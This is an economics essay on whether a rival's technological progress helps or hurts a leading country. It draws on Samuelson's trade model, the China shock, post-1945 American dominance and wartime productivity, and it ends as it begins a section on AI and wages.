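The episode also shows a limit to how much other countries can benefit from a leader's inventions. Inventors work on the problems of the largest and most profitable market, which by 1900 was the United States. A country with different resources may be free to copy the leader's machines but find them unprofitable to use.

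### How a leader's inventions reach other countries

In Baumol's regression, a country's position in 1870 predicts much of its later growth. His preferred explanation is that good policies matter a great deal but their benefits spill over to other industrial countries, although the regression taken literally implies that a country's own policies hardly matter. If a German carmaker finds a cheaper way to weld, French and Italian carmakers selling to the same customers must copy the method, find a substitute or lose sales. The firms furthest behind have the most to copy, so the gaps close.

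Baumol argues that the benefits of investment also spill over to other countries. If one country invests heavily in car factories, it will make more cars and buy more of its shoes abroad, which raises wages in the country that makes shoes. But his figures do not support this. Germany's stock of buildings and equipment grew thirtyfold between 1870 and 1979, and Britain's sixfold. If the benefits had spread evenly, German and British wages would have risen at similar rates. Instead, German real wages rose more than four times as much as British ones. This is only one pair of countries, but it suggests that a follower can borrow a leader's ideas and must still pay for its own factories. Verma (2024) likewise finds that accumulating inputs such as capital contributed much more to convergence than earlier research had shown.

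By the late twentieth century, borrowing technology had become easier. Richard Nelson and Gavin Wright argued in 1992 that the advanced countries had come to share a common technology. America's early lead in mass production had rested on cheap minerals and a large home market. By the 1960s the United States was importing almost every important mineral at world prices, and freer trade let foreign firms sell to the same customers. The newer technologies came out of laboratories as formulas and models that trained engineers in any country could learn, and other rich countries were by then training plenty of engineers.

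Wright (2007), in *Historical Foundations of American Technology*, concedes that he and Nelson failed to foresee the internet boom. From 1995 American productivity grew by 2–2.5% a year for a decade, mainly because of information technology, and Europe had no comparable surge. European firms could buy the same computers, but the gains came when firms reorganised their work around them, which American firms did sooner, especially in retail and wholesale trade.

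This experience led Wright to distinguish the industries that create a technology from those that use it. A country can be strong in one and weak in the other. In 1913 British firms supplied 87% of the spinning machinery traded between countries. They sold improved ring frames to new cotton industries around the world, so much of the benefit from using British machines went to other countries. Those frames also contributed to the collapse of Lancashire's own mills from the 1920s.

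### Owning a new industry or spreading its technology

Many scholars of international relations give a different reason why leadership makes a country richer. They argue that a country rises by dominating the "leading sectors" of its time, the new and fast-growing industries built on a major invention. It collects monopoly profits until others learn to make the product, and by then it may have moved on to the next one. The usual examples are British cotton textiles and, later, German chemicals. The economist Richard Freeman applied similar reasoning to the United States in 2006, warning that it would lose its "monopoly rents from being the lead country" as China and India trained large numbers of scientists and engineers who worked for low pay.

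In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) tests this view against a rival explanation. Most industries can use general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, and keep finding new uses for them. Their main effect on an economy comes decades after the invention, once ordinary firms have changed their equipment and methods. A country then needs a wide supply of competent engineers more than it needs the most brilliant inventors or the dominant supplier.

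The two explanations predict different outcomes for Japan. Between 1960 and 1990 its leading sectors grew faster than America's, and it dominated the production of important electronic components. If monopoly profits were decisive, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up in productivity and income per head. Ding similarly attributes America's rise before 1914 to a large supply of mechanical engineers and the spread of machine-made interchangeable parts.

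Ding's argument rests on only three historical cases, and Japan had other troubles in the 1990s, including an ageing population. Ding also asks which great power grows fastest, which is a narrower question than whether the others prosper. Still, the argument fits what happened to American productivity after 1995, and it explains how a country can gain from a technology it neither invented nor controls.

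Monopoly profits from a technology are often small compared with the gains from using it. Suppose a country's firms earn monopoly profits from foreign customers worth 1% of its GDP. If the same technology raises productivity by 10% in industries that make up half the economy, using it adds 5% to GDP. A follower that adopts it just as widely gets the same 5%, less what it pays the leader's firms. The follower would be much worse off if those firms could charge most of what the technology is worth to its users. They can do so only while customers have no other supplier and cannot build a substitute.

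## Can a rival's progress make the leading country poorer?

A rival's progress can make the leading country poorer if the rival gets better at making what the leader exports. That loss cannot exceed what the leader gains from trade, and economists who measured how China's rise affected large economies found almost no effect. However, many American factory workers lost a great deal, and on average they had not recovered two decades later.

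### Which goods the rival gets better at

The theory dates from the years after the Second World War, when the worry was that the leading country's progress would hurt its rivals. The trade economist Paul Krugman recounts that some Europeans thought the United States had become too productive for their countries ever to compete. In 1953 the British economist John Hicks turned this fear into a theory of what he called the "long-run dollar problem".

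Hicks showed that growth abroad can help or hurt a country, depending on which goods foreigners get better at making. A country's imports become cheaper if foreigners get better at making what it buys from them, but its exports sell for less if they get better at making what it sells. Harry Johnson, in *Increasing productivity income price trends trade balance*, summarised Hicks's conclusion that American progress imposed a real loss on other countries because it was concentrated in goods that Americans would otherwise have imported.

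Half a century later, Samuelson (2004) asked in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* whether Chinese progress could do the same to the United States. His example has two countries and two goods, which we can call machines and shirts.

| | Workers | Machines per worker | Shirts per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| China | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

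An American worker makes 40 times as many machines as a Chinese worker, but only 2.5 times as many shirts. People in both countries spend half their income on each good, which allows a simple measure of living standards:

real income per head = √(machines consumed × shirts consumed) ÷ population

Without trade, each country puts half its workers into each industry. The United States makes 100 machines and 25 shirts, so its real income per head is 0.5. With trade, Americans make only machines and the Chinese make only shirts, 200 of each. One machine trades for one shirt, each country consumes 100 machines and 100 shirts, and income per head doubles in both countries. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a country gains by specialising in what it does relatively best, even if it is better at everything.

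The table shows what happens when China's productivity improves while American productivity stays the same. Samuelson worked out the case where China becomes four times as productive at making shirts and the case where it becomes sixteen times as productive at making machines. The two rows between them follow from the same assumptions.

| | Machines needed to buy one shirt | US income per head | China's income per head |
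|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, before any improvement | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| China 4 times better at shirts | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| China 4 times better at machines | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| China 8 times better at machines | 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| China 16 times better at machines | 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

When China gets better at making shirts, its 1,000 workers make 800 shirts and the price falls. Americans still sell 100 machines but now get 400 shirts for them, so their income doubles without any extra effort.

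If Chinese workers become four times as productive at making machines, nothing changes, because they still earn at least as much making shirts. Beyond that point, some of them switch to making machines, so fewer shirts reach the market and each shirt trades for more machines. Once their productivity in making machines has risen sixteenfold, a Chinese worker can make four machines in the time it takes to make one shirt, and so can an American. Neither country then has any reason to trade, and the United States loses everything it had gained from trade.

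If China improved even further at making machines, Americans would start to gain again, by making shirts and importing machines. The leader in this example is therefore worst off when its rival has the same relative strengths as it does.

Trade rarely disappears in practice, so Samuelson added a third good that both countries make at first. China then doubles its productivity in that good, and the United States stops making it. Americans now import the third good at the same price, in machines, as when they made it themselves. But Chinese workers have moved out of shirt-making, so the price of shirts in machines doubles. Americans end up with half as many shirts and the same amount of everything else, which cuts their real income by 20.6%. This loss comes from the higher price of a good the United States was already importing, so an analysis of only the industry that moved abroad would miss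 it.

### The limit on the loss

A rival's progress can at most eliminate a country's gains from trade, because the country can still produce for itself. In the two-good example, American income cannot fall below 0.5, since American workers can always make 100 machines and 25 shirts without trading with China. In the three-good case, the United States loses more than half its gain from trade but remains 26% better off than it would be without trade.

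The theory is therefore a poor argument for ending trade. If the United States stopped trading with China in the three-good case, it would also lose the remaining 26%. Samuelson warned that a democracy may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot" if it tries to defend itself with tariffs.

The limit applies to average income, so some groups can still end up worse off than they would be without trade. It also holds only if the country can return to making what it used to make. That may be hard in industries such as aircraft or cars, where a newcomer has to start on a huge scale and compete with established firms. If the skills and factories have gone, the country may for some years produce less on its own than it once did.

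### When do countries' interests conflict?

The mathematician Ralph Gomory and the economist William Baumol made the argument more general in a 2000 book, whose introduction is reprinted in the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade*. They argued that a rich country gains when a very poor partner acquires industries, because it can then buy more from that partner at low prices, but that beyond a certain point each further industry the partner acquires makes the rich country worse off. The partner may still be much poorer than the rich country at that point. They concluded that the United States benefits from progress in countries such as India and Indonesia, but does best by staying as far ahead as it can of France, Germany and Japan.

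They also explained why such conflicts are more common than they were in 1817, when David Ricardo set out the theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo's example was Portuguese wine and English cloth, and English winemakers could not acquire Portugal's climate. Today much of a country's advantage comes from skills that people elsewhere can learn. Industries can then be divided between countries in many ways, and the division that is best for one country is usually poor for its trading partner.

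Their theory shows that the conflict is possible, but not whether the United States has reached the point where it begins. At a Wilson Center conference in 2006, Phillip Swagel of the American Enterprise Institute accepted Samuelson's reasoning but argued that China's rise had benefited Americans by making manufactured goods cheaper. Baumol said that two centuries of productivity growth would probably far outweigh any losses from trade.

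Samuelson told the same conference that American innovation had lowered British living standards between 1880 and 1920, while Japan's later rise had not lowered American ones. The claim about Britain is too strong if it means an absolute fall, since British output per head kept growing for most of that period. The 2004 paper more carefully describes imitators' progress as a headwind that slows the leader's growth. Slower growth would reduce the leader's gains without reversing them.

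### How much depends on trade?

Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, argued that such effects were too small to matter for large economies. He compared the growth of American real output per hour with the growth of purchasing power, which values exports by the imports they pay for and so grows more slowly than output when the terms of trade worsen. Between 1959 and 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power by 1.87%. Between 1973 and 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%.

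Americans lost about 1.4% of income to worsening terms of trade over the seventeen years of the second period. But 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power came from slower productivity growth at home. Krugman found similar results for Europe and Japan.

The main reason is that Americans produced mostly for one another and exported only about 10% of their output. As a rough rule, the percentage of national income a country loses equals the share of output it exports multiplied by the percentage fall in its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. If the terms of trade fall by 10%, a country that exports 10% of its output loses about 1% of its income, and a country that exports 60% loses about 6%.

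Krugman accepted that a rival's progress could make a country poorer. In *Fresh thoughts from a saltwater economist*, an interview with Ragan (1997), he agreed that Brazil lost out when Malaya began exporting rubber grown from smuggled Brazilian trees. In *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* (1995), he and Anthony Venables found "some justification" for worries that competition from poor countries could lower living standards in rich ones.

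The case for relying on domestic productivity is weakest for countries that trade heavily and sell only a few products. Kevin Fletcher, writing for the IMF (2025), imagines a small country that mainly exports one type of robot. If foreign competitors invent a better one, the effect could be devastating. A large economy sells many products, and foreign progress tends to lower the prices of its imports as well as its exports.

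### What China's rise did to national incomes

China is the best recent test, because its exports grew twelvefold in real terms between 1990 and 2007. *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* (Hsieh and Ossa, 2016) estimated how much productivity rose in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007. It then used a model of world trade to calculate how these increases alone would have affected real income. Across the fourteen largest economies, the total effect ranged from a loss of 0.2% to a gain of 0.2%. For an American with an income of $60,000, that is a loss or gain of at most $120 a year.

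The effects were small partly because imports from China made up only 1.3% of spending in the average country in 2007. Chinese productivity growth was also not strongly biased towards the goods that other countries exported, so gains and losses largely cancelled out.

Samuelson's harmful case requires such a bias. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang tested this case in *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2014) by simulating two futures with the same average productivity growth in China. In one, every industry improved equally. In the other, China's weakest industries caught up fastest, which ought to hurt rich countries if Samuelson was right. Instead, the average gain across 74 other countries was 0.42% when the weak industries caught up and only 0.01% when all improved equally. The United States also gained much more from the uneven growth.

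The result differs from Samuelson's because the world has more than two countries. The effect on Americans depends on how closely China resembles all the suppliers to the American market taken together. China was already strong in clothing, which many countries made well, and weak in computers and office machinery, which few did. When China gets better at making computers, it adds to the supply of something scarce. This is a strong objection to generalising about trade from a two-country example, though it depends on those skills being scarce.

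Other work finds larger benefits once investment has had time to respond. Zylkin estimates that trade with China accounted for 1.2% of the rest of the world's economic growth between 1993 and 2007, and 8.8% between 2008 and 2011. These are shares of growth, so if the rest of the world had grown by 50% in the first period, China's contribution would have been about 0.6 percentage points.

### What it did to factory workers

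In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American areas more exposed to competition from Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Their later review, *The China shock*, considers these costs alongside the benefits to consumers. Few displaced workers left the affected areas, although economists had expected them to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the losses more widely.

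In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization, to 2019. By the end, the areas exposed to Chinese imports had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they lost in it, but the workers who were there at the start did worse. Those who began in manufacturing were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid jobs in other sectors, and less likely to move to another area. Workers who already had low pay and no degree lost the most.

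Autor and colleagues attribute the recovery in employment almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Many of these jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, and they tended to pay relatively little. Employment in these places recovered, even though many of their former factory workers did not.

Losses of this kind were not inevitable. They were large in the United States and Britain, where imports from China rose sharply and exports to China did not. They were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China. In Japan, areas that specialised in industries where imports from China grew quickly gained jobs, because their firms bought cheaper parts and exported more.

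### Why both findings can be true

A country can gain slightly on average while some of its workers lose heavily, because the average spreads their losses over everyone. In 1994 Krugman examined the economist Lester Thurow's claim that trade deficits had pushed a million Americans out of factories and into services, and that factory jobs paid 30% more. Those workers were less than 1% of the workforce, so the average wage would have fallen by less than 0.3%. If cheaper imports also cut everyone's cost of living by 0.5%, the average worker would be better off. But each of the million, whose pay might have fallen from $130 to $100 a day, would still be about 23% worse off.

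Krugman used this arithmetic to show that trade could not explain a 6% fall in American real wages. He later accepted, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, that soaring imports had been a significant shock to some American workers. The two positions are compatible because a cost can be small for the country but very large for the people who bear it.

The two kinds of research also measure different things. Autor and colleagues compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so their results cannot show whether the country as a whole gained. The trade models estimate the overall effect on the country, but they can easily leave out the harm from years without work.

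A country gains overall when the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Samuelson objected that economists often don't check whether anyone has paid that compensation. Someone who lost a factory job at 50 would share in the gain only if they received compensation or found a new job at similar pay.

### When AI and robots would produce the harmful case

AI and robots would hurt a leading country through trade if they helped its rivals most in the goods and services it now exports. Suppose the leader exports software, engineering design and financial services, and imports clothes and electronics. Robots that made foreign clothing factories more productive would lower the price of its imports, but AI that let foreign firms do design work without a large staff of experienced engineers would lower the price of its exports.

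The danger would be greater if many countries gained the same abilities at once. In the simulations by di Giovanni and colleagues, rich countries benefited from China's progress in computers because few other countries made them well. If any country could rent AI that does skilled work, those skills would no longer be scarce, and the leader would have many competitors. Countries might also become so alike in what they do relatively well that they had less reason to trade, as in Samuelson's sixteenfold case.

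Whether the leader ended up poorer would depend on how much AI raised its own productivity. Suppose AI raises a country's output by 10%, but competition cuts the price of its exports by 20% relative to its imports. If it exports 10% of its output, its real income still rises by about 8%. If it exports 60%, its real income falls by about 3%. Foreign progress would therefore make a large economy such as the United States poorer as a whole only if its terms of trade fell very steeply or its own productivity grew very little. Small countries that depend on a few skilled exports could lose much more.

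## Did American prosperity after 1945 depend on having no rivals?

American prosperity after 1945 owed little to the ruin of other industrial countries. The United States sold too little abroad for weak foreign competition to explain a doubling of living standards, and its income per head grew fastest after Europe and Japan had largely rebuilt. Weak competition benefited some Americans, especially car and steel workers, but mostly at the expense of other Americans.

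### The case that dominance made America rich

Edward Conard opens *Unintended Consequences* by arguing that the Second World War wrecked Europe's and Japan's infrastructure, which gave American companies "an open playing field for growth" until those countries caught up decades later. The journalist Catherine Rampell made the same point by joking that politicians who want another post-war boom need only destroy their rivals' factories and keep their own. *Soft Bigotry of Low Expectations, U.S. Growth Version*, a critique from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, quotes both.

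The blogger elilee476 explains in more detail how this could have enriched Americans. Japan lost its factories in the war and had to buy industrial goods from the United States. With no foreign supplier to undercut them, American firms could charge more than their costs required and share the extra income with their workers. That extra income disappeared once Japan and Europe rebuilt and began to compete in industries such as cars and electronics. The blogger compares postwar America to Google, which can pay its staff and shareholders well because it has a near-monopoly on internet search.

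The United States did dominate the world economy after 1945. The table shows shares of world output, calculated from Angus Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*

| Share of world output | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Western Europe | 34% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| Japan | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |

Popular accounts give higher figures than Maddison's. Time magazine puts the American share of world income at 40% just after the war, and American Heritage magazine puts the American share of world production at more than half when the war ended. Maddison's figure is lower partly because the estimates adjust for low prices in poor countries, and partly because it is for 1950, when other countries had had five years to recover. A share above half is more believable for factory goods than for total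 output. By 2007 the American share of world manufacturing was 20%, according to *Manufacturing output as a percent of world manufacturing output, 2007*.

The timing partly supports the argument. Europe and Japan had largely caught up by the early 1970s, and American productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973. But the American share of world output fell during the boom and then stopped falling. *Chart of the Day* (mjperry, 2011) uses US Department of Agriculture figures to show that the share stayed at about 26% from 1969 to 2011, the decades when Americans worried most about foreign competition.

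### When did Americans pull ahead?

The American lead was already large before the First World War. In *Two Centuries of Economic Growth*, Gordon (2004) found that output per head in twelve European countries was 93% of the American level in 1870 and 74% in 1913. It had fallen to 56% by 1950 and was back at 74% by 1973.

The two world wars greatly widened the gap between the American and western European economies, mainly by holding Europe back. On Maddison's figures, American output grew 2.8-fold between 1913 and 1950, while western Europe's grew only about 1.5-fold. A country's lead can widen in this way without its own people becoming any richer than they would otherwise have been.

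Gordon finds that American output per head stayed close to its long-run path between 1870 and 2000, growing by an average of 1.81% a year, which doubles it every 38 years. The main acceleration above that trend came between 1963 and 1973, when European and Japanese firms were already serious competitors. If the absence of rivals had caused the boom, growth should have been fastest just after 1945 and slowed as Europe and Japan recovered.

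This test is not decisive, because Gordon attributes the surge after 1963 to more women and teenagers taking jobs. Output per hour is a better guide to how well American firms were doing, and it grew fastest from 1938 to 1950 and second fastest from 1950 to 1973. That order fits the argument that prosperity depended on American dominance a little better, though the first period began before the war had damaged any rival's factories.

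### How much could foreign sales have added?

The strongest evidence against the argument is how little the United States exported. Krugman points out that exports were only about 4% of GDP in the Eisenhower years (1953–1961), and that many went to Canada and Mexico.

Suppose that a lack of competitors let American firms charge foreigners 20% more than they otherwise could have. On exports worth 4% of GDP, that adds:

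20% × 4% = 0.8% of GDP

Living standards doubled over the same generation, while even a 50% markup would have added only 2% of GDP. A steady markup would also have raised income only once, rather than making the economy grow year after year. If competition had gradually removed a gain of 0.8% between 1950 and 1973, it would have slowed growth by less than 0.04 percentage points a year.

The low export share was partly a result of the war, since countries in ruins had little to spend on American goods. But it still limits how much Americans could have earned from having no rivals. EPI notes that American exports grew substantially faster after 1979, when foreign competition was much stronger.

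The recovery of Europe and Japan could also have hurt Americans by worsening their terms of trade. Real GDP doesn't measure this kind of loss, but command-basis GDP does. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis manual *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2012) explains that command-basis GDP values exports and imports using the prices of what Americans buy, whereas real GDP uses the prices of what they produce. If a country produces $1,000 of goods, exports $40 of them and the price of its exports falls by 10%, its real GDP is unchanged but its command-basis GDP falls by 0.4%, to $996. Krugman's 1994 comparison of output with purchasing power used an older version of this measure.

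EPI calculates that changes in export and import prices reduced American command-basis GDP, which measures what the country's output can buy, by less than 3% between 1947 and 2014, or about 0.04% a year. Expensive oil in the 1970s caused almost all of the loss. This net figure is the right one for judging whether the recovery of America's rivals made the country poorer, even though it could hide a fall in the price of American cars offset by cheaper Japanese televisions, because Americans gained those televisions from the same recovery.

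### Could firms have earned the rents at home?

Rents from the home market would not have added to national income. With few imports to compete against, American carmakers probably charged more in Ohio as well as in France, but a high price paid by an American buyer to an American firm only moves income from one resident to another.

The comparison with Google fails because nearly all of Google's customers work somewhere else, so its monopoly profits come from outside the firm. The United States in the 1950s sold about 96% of its output to its own residents. If every American industry had charged 20% too much, American workers would have paid the higher prices as consumers.

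Some critics of the argument go further and say that the destruction abroad made Americans poorer. Krugman reasons that a country cannot gain from trade if it has nobody to trade with. The blogger DBx (2023), in *Quotation of the Day*, adds that people see the American factories that thrived but not the foreign goods that Americans never received. Both are probably right that the destruction hurt Americans, but in John Hicks's theory it could have hurt or helped them, depending on which industries the war destroyed. Because the United States traded so little, the harm was probably small too.

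### Did the war improve American factories?

Another version of the argument is that the war made the United States itself more productive. American factories built ships and aircraft remarkably fast, and in a 2016 book Gordon argued that manufacturers permanently kept what they had learned, because people do not forget how to do things efficiently. The economic historian Alexander Field tested this claim and found the opposite.

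Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, compared American manufacturing in 1941, before most of the military spending, with 1948, when factories were making civilian goods again and unemployment was only 3.8%. He calculated the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) as follows:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.7 × growth of hours worked) − (0.3 × growth of capital)

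| Growth per year in manufacturing | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43% | 1.98% |
| Hours worked | 1.22% | 1.94% |
| Capital | 1.11% | 3.90% |
| TFP | 3.25% | −0.55% |

Manufacturers had far more buildings and equipment in 1948 than in 1941, but their output grew by less than the extra labour and capital should have produced. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) gives a newer and larger estimate of the fall in total factor productivity, 1.4% a year, which would have left it about 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941.

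Field's explanation is that most of what manufacturers learned during the war was useless afterwards. Workers became very quick at building B-24 bombers and Liberty cargo ships, but production of most such equipment ended with the war. Meanwhile, carmakers got no practice at making cars. When steel was scarce, builders learned to support factory roofs with kiln-dried timber, but they had little use for the method once they could buy steel again.

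The rest of the economy did better. TFP in private business outside farming rose by 1.29% a year between 1941 and 1948, led by shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies. These industries got little new equipment during the war, so their managers may have learned to do more with what they had. Gordon could therefore be right that some wartime lessons lasted, but they lasted mainly in industries that hardly competed with foreign firms.

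Manufacturing did not make up for it later, either. Its TFP grew by 1.49% a year between 1949 and 1973, less than half the rate of the 1930s and less than a third of the 1920s rate of 5.12%. To argue that the war helped, one would have to show that TFP growth in manufacturing would have slowed even more without it.

DBx (2023), in another *Quotation of the Day*, reproduces a passage from Field's 2022 book on the subject. In it, Field calls the link between wartime production and post-war prosperity a mirage, and describes the economy's capabilities in 1948 as "almost entirely attributable to conditions already in place in 1941".

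### What else could explain the boom?

Krugman admits that nobody really knows why the post-war economy did so well. His best guess is that stable conditions let businesses make full use of inventions they already had, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine.

Gordon's history supports this. Both technologies were invented in the late nineteenth century but took decades to come into wide use. Only 16% of American homes had electricity in 1912, compared with 68% in 1929. Two wars and the economic chaos between them delayed Europe, which exploited the same inventions about forty years later than the United States.

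According to Wright, American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the post-war decades, with the fastest gains in transport, energy and trade. Firms began to move goods in standard containers and to carry truck trailers on trains, while new highways and pipelines made deliveries cheaper. Many of these improvements helped Americans adapt to the car, for example by moving to the suburbs. American trucking companies did not compete with Japanese ones, so the wartime bombing of Japan can hardly explain their success.

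Education and public research also expanded. The GI Bill, which helped veterans go to college, and other support for higher education produced an unprecedented supply of scientists and engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Mastering a New Role* (1993) reports that the federal government paid for 57% of American research and development in 1955 and 65% in 1960. In 1965 the share of the workforce made up of scientists and engineers in research was nearly three times as large in the United States as in its main industrial competitors.

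Research explains growth in the 1950s less convincingly than education does. About half of all American research and development in that decade was for defence, and most of the defence money went on developing weapons with no civilian market. The benefits of basic research also arrive slowly. Clark, in *The foundations of U.S. economic preeminence, 1945-2025*, cites typical lags of three to four decades between a breakthrough and its greatest commercial effect, so a discovery made in 1955 would have had its greatest effect in about 1990.

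Unions were strong in these years, taxes on the rich were high and wage gaps were narrow. Krugman claims only that such policies do not appear to have hindered growth. They probably affected who received the extra income more than how much of it there was.

### Rents in cars and steel

Dominance did allow some industries to pay more than they otherwise could have. The economic historian Richard Langlois argues that the damage to foreign competitors gave American manufacturers rents (profits above what competition would have allowed) through the 1960s. He adds that it also let badly run firms and inefficient practices survive.

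The National Academy of Engineering likewise says the car and steel industries were relatively immune to foreign competition because American firms could produce on a huge scale for their home market. Most of these firms put little effort into improving how they made things. By the late 1970s this had become a handicap, because Japanese firms had developed faster and more flexible ways to design and build products.

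The best evidence of how workers shared in these rents comes from the Rust Belt, the heavy-manufacturing region around the Great Lakes, which had 51% of American factory jobs in 1950. In *Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt* (2023), Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian found that the region's factory workers earned 13% more than factory workers elsewhere in the country in 1950. The gap stayed between 12% and 16% until 1980, then fell to 5% by 2000.

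Differences in education, age and sex explain almost none of the gap, and living costs in the region's cities were only about 2% higher in 1966. The region's service workers earned slightly less than the national average in 1950, so the extra pay was specific to factory work. Strong unions were the likely reason. The average Rust Belt manufacturing industry had a strike or lockout involving at least 1,000 workers in 19.2% of years between 1958 and 1977, compared with 2.8% in manufacturing elsewhere.

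If 30% of American workers had factory jobs in 1950, and about half of those jobs were in the Rust Belt, a 13% wage premium for Rust Belt factory workers would have raised the country's average wage by roughly 2%. The true benefit was smaller, because other American workers paid more for cars, refrigerators and anything else that contained steel.

The premium also contributed to its own end. Alder and colleagues built a model in which a union demands a share of a firm's rents without knowing how well the firm is doing. If the union asks for too much, the firm refuses and a strike stops production. Both the payments and the strikes reduce profits, so the firm invests less and its productivity grows more slowly. Customers then switch to goods made in other parts of the country, and the jobs follow. An earlier version, *Competition and Productivity Growth in the Rust Belt* (Alder, Lagakos and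 Ohanian, 2017), documented slow productivity growth in the region's main industries.

The Rust Belt's share of American factory jobs fell by 18 percentage points between 1950 and 2000. In the model, labour conflict alone produces a fall of about 9 points, while foreign competition alone produces a fall of 1 point and has almost no effect before the mid-1970s. These results concern the location of factories within the United States, so they cannot show how many factory jobs the country as a whole lost to imports. But they suggest that the region's high-wage factories were in trouble long before foreign competition became strong.

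### The dollar, trade rules and foreign talent

Dominance also gave the United States advantages that do not show up in export prices. After the war, the dollar became the benchmark for the world's currencies. When foreign governments and banks want to hold dollars as a reserve, they lend to the United States at lower interest rates than it would otherwise pay. The yearly value of this is roughly:

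foreign lending as a share of GDP × reduction in the interest rate

If foreigners lend a country an amount equal to 10% of its GDP and accept an interest rate one percentage point lower than they otherwise would, the country gains 0.1% of GDP a year, or 0.5% if they lend 50% of GDP. Foreigners held far fewer American assets relative to GDP in the 1950s than they do today, so the benefit during the boom was probably nearer the lower figure. The dollar also remained the main reserve currency after Europe and Japan recovered, so its role cannot explain why American growth slowed in the 1970s.

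The United States also had great influence over the rules of trade. Macmillan's *Economy*, a textbook chapter, describes how the new monetary system and the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade served the American aim of an open world market. Clark counts that agreement and the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe among the decisions behind later American prosperity. Americans exported little, so the immediate gain was limited, though it would have grown as trade did. American leaders used much of their influence to help rebuild the countries whose weakness is supposed to have made America rich.

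Foreign talent may have been worth more in the long run. Wright reports that by the mid-1950s American research universities were the best in the world and were starting to attract students from everywhere. The National Academy of Engineering adds that Americans could for a time expect to capture virtually all the economic returns on their research, because few foreign firms could use it. This is probably the most plausible way a lack of rivals raised American incomes, but the academy did not estimate by how much.

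### Countries that boomed without dominance

Western Europe and Japan grew faster than the United States, even though they had no dominance to exploit. Macmillan gives GDP per head in 2005 dollars for four countries.

| | 1950 | 2011 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $15,136 | $42,244 | 2.8-fold |
| Britain | $9,669 | $32,079 | 3.3-fold |
| France | $6,475 | $29,476 | 4.6-fold |
| Japan | $2,329 | $31,587 | 13.6-fold |

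Industry shows the same pattern. According to Against the Current's *The Deep Roots of U.S. Economic Decline*, industrial productivity grew 2.8% a year in the United States between 1950 and 1975, compared with 5.0% in France, 5.4% in Germany and 8.3% in Japan. At those rates, productivity doubled in the United States and rose about sevenfold in Japan.

A country could therefore become rich in these decades while facing a much stronger competitor. This does not mean that the United States would have grown faster with a smaller lead, since some of the growth in other countries was ordinary catching up.

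The period after 1973 is even harder to reconcile with the argument from dominance. The table shows growth in total output, calculated from Maddison's estimates.

| Growth per year | 1950–73 | 1973–98 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Western Europe | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Japan | 9.3% | 3.0% |

Growth slowed even more in the countries competing with America than in America itself. If Americans had lost their prosperity to those competitors, the competitors should have kept booming. Causes that affected all of these countries, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s and the fading of gains from electricity and the car, fit this pattern better.

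The United States also pulled ahead again despite having strong rivals. Clark compares it with ten other rich countries, whose average GDP per worker reached just over 80% of the American level by the 1980s. They stopped catching up in the 1990s and have since slipped back somewhat, even though their factories had recovered from the war long before. In 2023 American GDP per worker was about 25% higher than theirs.

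## What made wages rise with productivity, and would AI break the link?

Wages rose with productivity because machines could do only some of the work, so better machines made the people who did the rest more valuable. AI that could do all the work would break this link, because no employer would pay a worker more than a machine costs for the same job. In 2026 American workers' share of income fell to a record low, but most of the decline came before today's AI.

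### When workers receive a fixed share

The simplest account of wages that follow productivity uses the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = A × capital^α × workers^(1 − α)

Here A stands for technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters relative to labour. If α is 0.4, 1% more workers produce 0.6% more output. A country whose 100 workers produce $10 million a year would therefore gain about $60,000 from one more worker. Competing firms bid the wage up to that amount, and no firm will pay more, so:

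wage = (1 − α) × output per worker

If output per worker doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, the wage doubles from $60,000 to $120,000, whether the growth comes from better technology or more machines. The elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is exactly one, so workers' share of income stays at 60% even when machines become cheaper.

This formula fitted the American economy quite well for half a century. Workers received between 60% and 65% of national income from the Second World War until 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). But the formula takes α as given, so it does not explain why workers' share should stay fixed. An invention that lets machines take over people's work raises α.

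### How an invention can lower the wage

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gives a simple test of whether an invention will raise or lower wages. Wages will rise if the invention makes firms want more workers at the old wage, and fall if it makes them want fewer.

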